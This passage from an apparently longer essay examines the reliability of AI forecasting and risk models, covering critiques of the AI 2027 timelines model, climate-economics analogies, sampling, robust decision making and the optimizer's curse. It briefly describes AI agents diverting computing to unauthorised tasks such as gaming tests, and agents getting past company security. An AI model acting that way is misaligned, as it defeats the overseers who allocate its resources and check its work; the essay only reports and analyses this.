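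The forecasters were unsure how horizons would grow, so they used several curves. They gave 10% of the probability to growth that slows down, 45% to growth that is faster than exponential, and most of the rest to an exponential with a constant doubling time. In the faster-than-exponential case, the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

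T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 10 × T₀. If the first doubling takes the median 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, posted a long critique of the model. Its best-known finding, which follows from the formula, is that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the starting horizon. The table shows how long each curve takes to get from a horizon of 15 minutes, the model's starting value, to ten years of work at 2,000 hours a year. It leaves out the further speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research.

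| Change | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 months | 73 months |
| Starting horizon of 7.5 minutes | 38 months | 78 months |
| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 234 months |
| Required horizon of a month and a half | 29 months | 45 months |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 74 months | 147 months |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time, instead of 10% | 51 months | – |

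Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the result by eight months on the first curve and by more than 13 years on the second. When one reader made that change in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date stayed in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because some of the runs used the other curves.

The required horizon also has little effect on the date under the first curve. The two main forecasters disagreed by a factor of 80 about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs (ten years or a month and a half), yet their dates on this curve differ by only eight months. A sensitivity analysis would have found the forecast robust to both inputs, but that was because the curve had already determined the date. The 10% had the most influence on that date, and it was the same in every run of the original model, so the published range of dates didn't include any uncertainty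 about it.

The forecasters preferred a second version of the model. Its first step was to estimate when AI systems would score 1.5, their estimate for the best human, on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed that it would level off at 2.0, and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never reach the target. titotal also found that the simulation did not use the fitted curve, because the forecasters had entered their own dates for that step.

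### How the curve fitted the past

A backcast tests a forecasting curve by running it backwards and comparing it with what has already happened. titotal found that the faster-than-exponential curve, with the model's speed-up for AI research included, fitted METR's past measurements badly. The model estimated that AI currently makes research about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is plausible. But when run back to 2022, it gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools slowed research down that year.

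Even a good fit would not have shown that the equation was right, because different curves can fit the same data about equally well and give very different forecasts. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same 11 data points and found a negligible difference in fit. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust. Their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

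### What the authors conceded and what they kept

The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, tracing the poor backcasts largely to a bug in the code that interpolated the research speed-up. Fixing the bug alone moved the median arrival date by about nine months. One forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of the team's own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

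The corrected curve matched past horizons much better. The team had never run this test before publishing, so it does not claim much credit and said "we got lucky that it looks this good".

The team replied that titotal had changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds without changing the doubling time, which should move with it. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, a less capable system should start with a longer doubling time, so the whole curve should shift to the right. If the starting horizon is one millisecond and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the ten-year horizon arrives seven months later than before. If the curve shifts, so that doublings take 4.5 months only once the horizon reaches 15 minutes, the delay is 26 years.

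That is a fair account of what the curve means, and it shows that the nanoseconds are not absurd. But it also means that the starting horizon can't validly be varied on its own, as a routine sensitivity analysis would do. And it doesn't justify assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time rather than 5% or 20%.

The team argues for the shape of the curve on conceptual grounds. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR defines the length of a task by how long people take to do it. The horizon can reach infinity at a finite level of computing power and software only if it grows faster than exponentially at some point. Long tasks also repeatedly use the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at those skills should improve at all long tasks at once.

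titotal had objected that on this curve the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, and asked what could make a new model so much more reliable in that time, when neither computing power nor data would have changed much. The argument from infinity does not answer this, because it shows only that growth must speed up eventually. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, tried to estimate the rate from his own experience of coding. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He concluded that the team's curve speeds up too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but he found no better curve of similar simplicity. The team kept the curve, with a median of 8%, and now thinks it should originally have given faster-than-exponential growth more than 45%.

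titotal's broader conclusion was that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The team answered that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on LessWrong, praises titotal's technical work and finds the philosophical conclusions overconfident.

### The successor and its forecasts in 2026

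The AI Futures Model, released at the end of 2025, had a different structure from the old model and forecast a slightly different milestone, the arrival of an "automated coder". This milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The new model still relied on time horizons to specify how capable an automated coder must be.

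By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. Both forecasters had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. All four reasons concern data or parameters, and the equations stayed the same.

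In August the equations changed too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about how far growth would outpace an exponential. titotal had made similar complaints a year earlier.

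Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In its simplest form the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to spring 2028. The starting value now has its full effect. If today's uplift is 1.5, the wait is five months longer, whereas halving the starting horizon on the old curve added less than one. A planner has more to argue about with this structure, and the arguments are about things that people could measure. The measurements are still poor. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value for today's uplift, and at 1.04 the wait is more than three and a half years.

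The team also added a method based on the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him basically the same date, and he became slightly more confident as a result. This agreement deserves less weight than agreement between three separate forecasts would, because the methods feed into the same larger model and one person guessed the inputs to all of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the numbers.

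The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company reaches this milestone when it would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group published quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors, but thinks it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion. thezvi agrees with the direction of the shift but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

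The forecast is now back near the date that the first model gave before its bugs were fixed, but this doesn't vindicate that model. The same forecasters based the new date on a measurement of how fast one company is moving, while the old curve would have given much the same date even if AI could only do tasks a few nanoseconds long. The critique doesn't show that 2027 is wrong either. It removed one reason for believing the date, so the case for 2027 now depends on the later evidence.

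### How the team graded AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project began grading the predictions in *AI 2027*. In April it estimated that real events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The two estimates are not directly comparable because the team had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the August grading.

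The team says its section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was "very on-point", and its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind also seems right. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. As far as the team can tell, China has not merged its AI projects and put everything into acquiring computing power. The leading American companies' security falls short of the level in the scenario, since their own AI agents can get past it. The biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The survey the team had chosen to measure this shows no progress.

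These grades are honest, but they are for a written story. The team worked on it in parallel with the timelines model, which they used mostly as a check. Getting coding automation right is some evidence that the forecasters have good judgement about AI, but hardly any evidence that each doubling takes 10% less time.

### The same charge against climate economics

Economists had a similar argument a decade earlier about integrated assessment models, which combine simple models of the climate and the economy to calculate how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that these models are nearly useless for choosing policy. Some inputs, such as the discount rate, are arbitrary and have enormous effects. In his view, the damage function, which converts degrees of warming into lost output, has no basis in theory or data.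 The models are also of little use for assessing catastrophic warming, which matters most. He objected above all to the impression of precision, because a government that sees a figure in dollars per tonne will assume it was measured.

The damage function in climate-economy models shows how much the form of an equation can matter. In William Nordhaus's DICE, the best known of these models, damage grows roughly with the square of the warming. In 2012 Martin Weitzman proposed adding a term that grows with nearly the seventh power. The two versions give similar losses at 2°C, about 0.9% and 1.0% of output, but at 6°C they give 8% and 50%. Nobody has observed the damage at 6°C, so we can't check which version is closer, and no reasonable change to the coefficient of the squared term would produce Weitzman's curve.

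Modellers have replied that every climate policy rests on some view of the damage, and that putting the view into equations lets others criticise it. John Weyant, who has long organised comparisons between such models, defended them as tools for learning how the parts of the problem interact, which people can do without believing the final number. The AI Futures Project defends its own model in much the same way. This is a good defence of building and publishing models but a weaker one of the headline figure, which more people see than the equations.

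Epoch AI's GATE is also an integrated assessment model, but Pindyck's criticism applies to some parts of it more than others. Economists have long records of how investment adds to the stock of machinery, and engineers have decades of data on the price of computing power. The part that most resembles a damage function is the relation between computing power and the share of work that AI can do, because modellers can observe it only at low levels of computing power but need it most at high levels.

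Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI does 10% of all tasks today. On one curve, each tenfold increase in effective computing power automates another 10% of all tasks. On a second curve, each tenfold increase automates 10% of the tasks that remain. After one such increase the shares are 20% and 19%, too close for any survey of employers to tell apart. After nine, the first economy has automated everything, while people in the second still do about 35% of the tasks. If those remaining tasks limit how much the automated ones can produce, the two economies grow at very different rates. GATE's adjustable parameters are an advantage over fixed figures, but changing the parameters of one curve may never produce the other.

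GATE also leaves out the risk of catastrophe. Its outputs are purely economic, so a planner who uses it to decide how fast to go will see mainly the economic losses from going slowly.

### Order, sign and size

Automation may also change the relations that models of a post-automation economy depend on. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists have measured how workers respond to wages and how much households save only in economies where most people live by selling their labour. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that AI may change the relations to which its own model was fitted, and it separates findings about order and sign from findings about size.

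The delay model shows why it is useful to separate findings about size, order and sign, and what the limits of doing so are. Both changes of structure at the start of this section altered the size of the result for a five-year wait, from 73.4% to 69.3% with the stubborn 15 points of launch risk and to 55.6% with the careless rival. The order of the three strategies stayed the same under the first change but not the second. The sign of the effect of a short delay stayed the same under both, since waiting a few months is still better than launching at once. But even a short delay does harm if the rival's yearly hazard of launching is above about 0.21, and the planner can work out that limit only after putting the rival into the equations.

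## Do probability distributions or ranges repair the problem?

Distributions repair one fault of point values, which treat every input as exactly known. To use distributions in the delay model, an analyst first chooses one for each parameter. Suppose R, s and h each keep their original value with probability one half, halve with probability one quarter, and double with probability one quarter. The analyst then decides which parameters move together, and for now we assume none do. Finally, the analyst uses Monte Carlo sampling to score every strategy on thousands of draws.

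Three values for each of three parameters make only 27 combinations, so the exact results are easy to work out. A sample of 10,000 draws would usually match the results below to within about one percentage point.

| | Launch now | Wait five years | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a good outcome | 55.0% | 70.7% | 66.9% |
| Draws in which this strategy scores highest | 19% | 55% | 27% |
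| Draws in which it scores below 50% | 25% | 6% | 8% |
| Score in its worst draw | 20.0% | 38.1% | 38.7% |

The five-year wait has the highest average, as it did with point values. But it is the best choice in only slightly more than half of the draws, and the point values did not show this.

A planner who can't learn R before choosing should go by the average score, not the share of draws won in the second row. Suppose R is 0.1 with probability 60% and 0.8 with probability 40%, and the other inputs keep their original values. Launching now then scores highest in 60% of draws, and the five-year wait never does. Yet the five-year wait averages 74.0% and launching now only 62.0%, because an early launch does so badly when R is high. The share of draws won shows how often the planner would regret the choice after learning the truth.

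Sampling also shows which inputs matter most to the choice. With the distributions in the table, learning R before choosing is worth 1.1 percentage points, learning h is worth 0.6, and learning s is worth nothing. Learning all three is worth 2.4 points, more than the sum of the separate values, because the inputs interact. For instance, a high hazard favors launching at once only if the launch risk is low or progress is slow.

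But h came out as more important than R in the earlier test, which gave R the values 0.2 and 0.6 and h the values 1% and 5%. The two tests use the same equations and differ only in the spreads of the inputs. An input can therefore rank as the most important partly because the analyst gave it a wide distribution.

### Inputs that move together

The table assumes that R and s are independent. They may well not be, since a safety problem that makes today's launch very risky could also be slow to solve. If the highest R always comes with the lowest s, the middle values go together, and the lowest R comes with the highest s, the average for a five-year wait falls from 70.7% to 67.7%, and the share of draws below 50% rises from 6% to 25%. The spread was narrower under independence because a good value of one input could offset a bad value of the other.

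The link could also run the other way if alarming systems attract more safety research. When the highest R always comes with the highest s, the average rises to 73.6% and no draw falls below 63%. So with the same three distributions, the chance of a score below 50% ranges from zero to 25% depending on the link, and we have no data to show which link is right.

These results still depend on the three guessed values from the original model. The analyst has added guesses about how far off each value could be, how probable the different values are, and which inputs move together. This is an improvement because others can now dispute the uncertainty as well as the values, but it adds no evidence and doesn't fix any error in the model's structure.

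### Averaging the best policies

Some analysts sample correctly but misuse the draws. They find the best policy for each draw as if its values were certain, then present the average of those policies as the best policy under uncertainty. Climate economists did this for years with integrated assessment models.

The delay model shows what goes wrong. Suppose R is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.75, and h is independently equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05. Their averages are still the original 0.4 and 0.03, and s stays at 0.2.

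| Launch risk now, R | Yearly hazard, h | Best wait if both are known |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3 months |
| 5% | 5% | none |
| 75% | 1% | 13.8 years |
| 75% | 5% | 6.6 years |

These four waits average 5.2 years. With R and h at their means, the best wait is 5.6 years, so uncertainty seems to be a reason to launch sooner. But the single wait with the highest average score is 6.0 years, so uncertainty is really a reason to launch later. The two procedures answer different questions:

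averaged policy = E[the t that maximises G(t) for known R and h]

best policy under uncertainty = the t that maximises E[G(t)]

Uncertainty about R should not affect the second answer, because the score is linear in R. Uncertainty about h lengthens the wait, because the worlds that survive the first few years are mostly those with a low hazard, where waiting longer does less harm. The averaged policy mixes the effect of h with a spurious effect from R. The mistake lowers G by only about 0.15 percentage points here, since G is nearly flat around its peak, but an analyst who used the averaged policy to report the effect of uncertainty would get its direction wrong.

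*Optimal climate policy* (Crost and Traeger, 2013) found the same failure in DICE when the damage from warming is uncertain. The averaged policies were the wrong size and could even show the effect of uncertainty in the wrong direction. They could also contradict each other. The average rate of emission cuts could imply a stricter policy than the one without uncertainty, while the average spending on cuts implied a laxer one, or the reverse. This can happen because spending doesn't rise in proportion to the cuts, so a policy with the average rate of cuts may not have the average cost.

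Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, attribute the error to giving the simulated policymaker knowledge that the modeller lacks. In each run, the policymaker knows how strongly the climate responds to emissions and chooses accordingly. Averaging the results therefore assumes that everyone will learn the strength of this response just before they have to act. Such runs are still useful for sensitivity analysis and for calculating the value of perfect information.

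Analysts can use sampling correctly by scoring each candidate policy over all the draws and choosing the one with the highest average. This still commits the policymaker in advance to every later step. Lemoine and Rudik prefer to calculate a rule that sets each year's emissions according to the temperature reached and what people have learned by then. This takes far more computation than running a fixed plan many times, because the computer has to estimate the value of each possible future situation. Using a method of this kind, Jensen and Traeger (2013) found in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning* that uncertainty about the climate's response raises the best present-day carbon tax by about 25%.

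### Where the distributions come from

An engineer can often base a distribution on measured frequencies. Modellers of AI risk rely mostly on people's estimates, which differ enormously. Modellers who built an interactive version of Carlsmith's six-step argument note that one expert may say 15% where another says 80%, and that two weather forecasters would rarely disagree that much.

The model uses estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report. For each of the six steps, it takes the reviewers' median and fits a bell curve to the spread of their answers, measured in log odds so that no probability can fall below zero or exceed one. Multiplying the six distributions gives a distribution for the risk of catastrophe. In one chart, half of this distribution lies below a 1% risk and a tenth above 15%.

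This is a distribution of opinions. It would be narrow if every reviewer had read the same mistaken paper, and wide if one was right and the rest were guessing. It also leaves out some disagreement, because a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the division into six steps and gave no overall figure, and a curve fitted to the answers for each step can't include an objection to the steps. The modellers allow for such doubts by letting users combine the result with "outside view" arguments, such as the poor record of long-range predictions, but users must choose the weights. Participants in a later workshop suggested equal weights.

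Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asked language models for assessments instead. His economic model concerns firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks nobody authorised, such as gaming a test. As the agents divert more capacity, a shared loss that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely. Pinter collected three assessments from each of four language models for an imagined population of 10,000 software firms over one year.

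| Quantity | Central answers | Adverse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted if there were no common risk | 1% to 6.5% | – |
| Chance of a common loss if agents divert 10% of capacity | 0.5% to 2.5% | 8% to 30% |
| Income that remains after a common loss | 80% to 90% | 25% to 60% |

The adverse answers are the pessimistic ends of the ranges that the language models gave. With the central answers, the calculated yearly chance of a common loss runs from 0.10% to 1.33%, a factor of 13. The spread is wider than for either of the first two inputs because the result depends on both. If agents divert a share d of capacity and p is the chance of a loss at 10% diversion, then

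chance of a common loss = 1 − (1 − p)^(d / 10%)

The twelve assessments should also count as closer to four, because asking the same system again mostly produced a similar answer. The responses labelled Claude and GPT all put diversion without common risk at about 1% or 2%, and those labelled Gemini and Grok put it between 4% and 6.5%. The four systems may also share errors, since they presumably were trained on much of the same text.

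All twelve sets of central answers lead to a single equilibrium with little diversion, but the tails are less reassuring. In two of the 36 scenarios the language models also supplied, the chance of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. Pinter also combined values from within one response's ranges and found a case with three equilibria, in which the same economy could settle at low or high diversion. No language model had proposed that combination, and the survey provides no estimate of its probability. Sampling can therefore find such a case, but it can't establish how much weight to give it.

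Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating the model from data on what AI agents do. He had to set some inputs himself, including the scale of the agents' reward for diversion. Larger risks combined with different reward scales can also produce several equilibria.

### A few parameters or many

When nobody knows an input well, a modeller can guess it directly or split it into parts and guess those. People argued publicly about this choice after the research organisation Forethought published a model of a software intelligence explosion. The model estimates how far AI systems could improve AI software once they do the research themselves. Its core is four lines of code, but the paper devotes dozens of pages to estimating the inputs.

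One critic thought the method was far too elaborate for the evidence. The paper estimated that fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning could yield a gain of 3 to 30 times, and the critic asked why it could not be 300 times or 3 million. The critic expected the formal presentation to make most readers think the evidence had narrowed down the answer. Another commenter said that a result is only as accurate as its worst input, and that an openly vague guess would sometimes be better.

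The author replied that the model was simple and that the paper was long because it approached each input from several angles. Writing down the equations and sampling from ranges let others change the assumptions and see what followed. But the author agreed that the range for the limits of software was much too narrow and that widening it would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He or she also promised to add more warnings and removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim.

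The dispute over 3 to 30 shows how little a range can constrain the tails. Suppose a modeller treats 3 to 30 as a 90% interval and fits a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The probability of a value above 300 is then less than one in a million. If the interval is 1 to 100, which has nearly the same midpoint, that probability is about 0.8%, more than 10,000 times as high. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish those intervals, so a planner who worries about extreme cases is relying almost entirely on the modeller's choice of width and curve.

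Splitting an input helps if people know more about the parts than about the whole. Suppose a modeller can guess the whole to within a factor of eight. If they instead split it into nine independent factors and are typically off by a factor of two on each, the square-root rule gives a combined error of about a factor of eight, so they gain nothing. If the errors share a cause, the split makes the estimate worse. But some inputs are too vague to guess until someone splits them. Workshop participants who discussed the Carlsmith model wanted to replace "advanced capabilities" with skills that people can test, such as hacking, and to separate how hard it is to build an aligned system from how likely someone is to build a misaligned one.

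On balance, the author has the better case for using only four lines of code, because the critic could quickly find the weakest of so few inputs, and it might have gone unnoticed in a model with 50 guesses. But the critic has the better case on presentation. A reader who sees only the sampled results will not know that one guess largely determines them, so the modeller should say so beside the results.

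### Choosing without an agreed distribution

If people can't agree on distributions, they can still ask which strategy does tolerably well under all the assumptions they take seriously. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed this approach, called robust decision making, at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. It is meant for "deep uncertainty", where the parties don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Lempert and his coauthors doubt that subjective probabilities represent people's knowledge well when many uncertain inputs depend on each other, and suggest using such probabilities late in an analysis, once only a few uncertainties still matter.

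The method runs a model over hundreds to millions of possible futures and measures each strategy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best strategy for that future:

regret = best score available in that future − score of the chosen strategy

In the 27 combinations of the delay model, the largest regret is 65 percentage points for launching now, 15 for waiting five years and 29 for waiting ten. The five-year wait is therefore the robust choice, and the calculation needs no probabilities. Lempert and his colleagues then look for the futures in which the chosen strategy does worst. The five-year wait does worst when launch risk is low, progress is slow and the hazard is high, in which case the planner should have launched at once.

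*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two real uses. In one, a Southern California water agency tested its long-range plan against 200 sets of assumptions and found that costs ran at least 20% over the best estimate in about 120 of them. Costs were high when three conditions combined: less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. Reviewing the plan every five years and correcting it when needed reduced the high-cost cases to about 30. The agency chose to do these reviews and also to expand water recycling and storage early, which reduced the number to 25.

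The other case shows how a single number can reverse a policy recommendation. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 parameters over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most, the likelihood of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any share other than zero, the guarantee saved money. RAND could therefore show, without predicting what a future Congress would do, that the official estimates depended on an implausible assumption about it.

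Choosing the strategy with the smallest maximum regret can be too cautious, because one extreme future can determine the choice however unlikely it is. Suppose someone adds a future to the delay model in which a safety breakthrough comes in year eight, every launch before it fails and every launch after it succeeds. The largest regret of a five-year wait rises to 86 points, and the ten-year wait becomes the robust choice, even if the added future has a one-in-a-million probability. Using the distributions from the first table for all other futures, the ten-year wait has the better average result only if the added future's probability is above about 5%.

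Lempert and colleagues are aware of this. They list other faults of the rule, including that it may not yield a single best strategy and that people can manipulate it by misstating their expectations. They propose using regret to guide a discussion in which people see where each strategy fails, look for a better one, and finally judge which failures they can accept. That is sensible, but the final judgement again requires some view of how likely the futures are.

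People must also choose which futures to include. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) offers five scenarios for the AI transition, which differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is. In one of them, progress has flattened by late 2026, which METR's measurements contradict. A handful of scenarios is easy to discuss, but it can miss the combination of conditions that would make a plan fail. Robust decision making therefore uses far more, and Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. With the maximum-regret rule, though, including impossible futures leads to the excessive caution described above.

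### Imprecise probabilities

A planner who finds one distribution too precise and no distribution too vague can use a set of distributions, an approach called imprecise probability. One strategy beats another if its average score is higher under every distribution in the set. Lempert and colleagues mention the computational equivalent, in which the planner varies the probabilities as well as the inputs and checks how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

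If the planner accepts the distributions for s and h in the first table, and R is independent of both, only the mean of R affects the averages. Waiting five years is the best of the three strategies when that mean is between about 0.22 and 0.64. Two planners who estimate the mean at 0.3 and 0.6 would therefore make the same choice, so they don't need to agree on a distribution for R.

If the set includes means from 0.1 to 0.7, the method leaves the choice open, because no strategy beats another throughout. Launching now is best at the low end, waiting five years in the middle, and waiting ten years at the high end. A common way to force a choice is to pick the strategy whose lowest average is highest. That rule selects ten years, which averages 64.0% at a mean of 0.7, against 62.8% for five years. But if the mean is really 0.1, ten years averages 71.1%, five years 81.6% and an immediate launch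 90.0%. A planner who follows the rule therefore gains about one point over five years if the mean is 0.7, but loses about 19 points relative to an immediate launch if it is 0.1. A planner unwilling to take that risk needs evidence that narrows the set, or some reason from outside the model to prefer one strategy.

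## How much weight should the output get against other evidence?

A planner who has run a simulation usually has other evidence too, such as expert forecasts or the history of earlier technologies. Suppose a model says that a strategy cuts the risk of catastrophe 3-fold, give or take a factor of 2, while everything else the planner knows suggests 1.2-fold, give or take a factor of 1.5. The standard rule for two independent estimates is to average them, weighting each by one divided by its squared error. Because these errors are factors, the planner counts in doublings:

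combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates and σ₁ and σ₂ their typical errors. The model's 3-fold cut is 1.58 doublings with an error of 1, and the other estimate is 0.26 doublings with an error of 0.58. The weights are therefore 1 and 2.9, so the model gets about a quarter of the total. The average is 0.60 doublings, or about 1.5-fold, give or take a factor of 1.4.

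Because of the squares, the result depends heavily on how accurate the modeller claims to be. If the model is actually off by a typical factor of 4, its weight should be a quarter as large, and the combined estimate falls to 1.3-fold. A product of four guesses, each about as good as METR's untested guesses of task length, would be off by a factor of about 8. The combined estimate would then be 1.24-fold, close to what the planner believed before running the model.

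### When the rule fails

The rule counts the same evidence twice if both estimates rest on the same assumptions. Suppose the forecasters behind the 1.2-fold figure took their view of safety progress from the same paper as the modeller, so that the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The model should then get 7% of the weight instead of 25%. The combined estimate is 1.27-fold, give or take a factor of 1.5, which is no more precise than the forecasters' estimate alone. A planner who didn't know about the shared paper would still report 1.5-fold and think it more accurate than it is.

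Averaging also makes little sense when the estimates differ by far more than their stated errors would predict. If the model's output were 30-fold instead of 3-fold, with the same stated error, the rule would give 2.7-fold. Two estimates with these errors should typically differ by a factor of about 2.2, but these would differ by a factor of 25. That would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so at least one of the stated errors is almost certainly wrong. The planner should find out which before using the 2.7-fold figure, which neither source supports.

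### The optimizer's curse

When a planner scores several strategies and picks the highest, the winner's score needs a further discount. Suppose three strategies are equally good and a model scores each with an independent error, where one standard deviation is a factor of two. The strategy with the luckiest error comes top, and it typically looks about 1.8 times better than it is. This is because the highest of three draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the centre, and 2^0.85 is about 1.8. With ten equally good strategies, the factor is 2.9. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

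The top-scoring strategy tends to be overrated even if each strategy's score is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The top scorer's score is at least as high as that of the truly best strategy, and its true value is no higher. The model must therefore overrate the top scorer by at least as much as it overrates the best strategy, and its error on the best strategy averages zero.

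The optimizer's curse is weaker when the strategies differ more. The table shows this for three strategies with independent factor-of-two errors, using figures from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) converted into factors.

| True gap between each strategy and the next | How much better the winner looks than it is | Chance that the winner is truly the best |
|---|---|---|
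| None | 1.8 times | – |
| Factor of 2 | 1.45 times | 73% |
| Factor of 4 | 1.16 times | 92% |
| Factor of 8 | 1.05 times | 98% |

The original paper understated the curse for strategies that differ, because the simulation behind its figures contained an error. A consultant noticed the error.

Shared errors reduce the curse, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't change which strategy scores highest. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil is there. Strategies compared in a single simulation also share errors. If three-quarters of the variance of each score comes from errors common to all three strategies, the factor of 1.8 falls to about 1.3. The delay model benefits only partly, because an error in R changes the score for launching now far more than the score for waiting five years.

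Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior estimate, which is what the planner would have expected before seeing the score, using the same weighting rule as before. Suppose the planner's prior for any strategy is that it leaves the risk unchanged, give or take a factor of 2. A familiar strategy scores a 2-fold cut in risk, give or take a factor of 1.4, and a novel one scores a 3-fold cut, give or take a factor of 4. The combined estimates are a cut of about 1.7-fold for the familiar strategy and 1.25-fold for the novel one, so the ranking reverses. If both scores had the same error, combining them with the prior would shrink both but keep their order.

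Ben-Haim objects that the planner has to get the prior from somewhere. *Hierarchical* Bayesian analysis can get it from the scores themselves, by using the whole set of options to estimate how much they really differ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had published a similar analysis, points out that both his paper and Smith and Winkler's take this approach. But three strategies provide little data for that estimate.

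Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The planner sets a minimum acceptable result, then picks the strategy that would still meet it under the largest error in its score, measured relative to that score's typical error. If a 1.2-fold cut is enough, the familiar strategy has the larger margin. If the planner needs a 2.5-fold cut, the familiar strategy falls short even if its score is exactly right, and only the novel one has any margin. The planner has to decide what result is good enough instead of guessing probabilities, which a government may find easier.

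### Allowing for a wrong model

A model's stated error seldom includes the chance that the whole model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for it, written with particle accelerators in mind. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

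P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same reasoning applies to a simulation that puts the risk from some AI strategy at 0.1%. If the simulation has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10% in that case, the planner should put the overall risk at about 2%.

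The delay model's results are much less extreme, but the model is much more likely to be wrong. It gives a five-year wait a lead of 13.4 percentage points over launching now. If the planner thinks the model is sound with probability 0.6, that lead counts for 0.6 × 13.4, or about 8 points. The two strategies would then be equal only if the other evidence favoured an immediate launch by about 20 points in the remaining 40% of cases.

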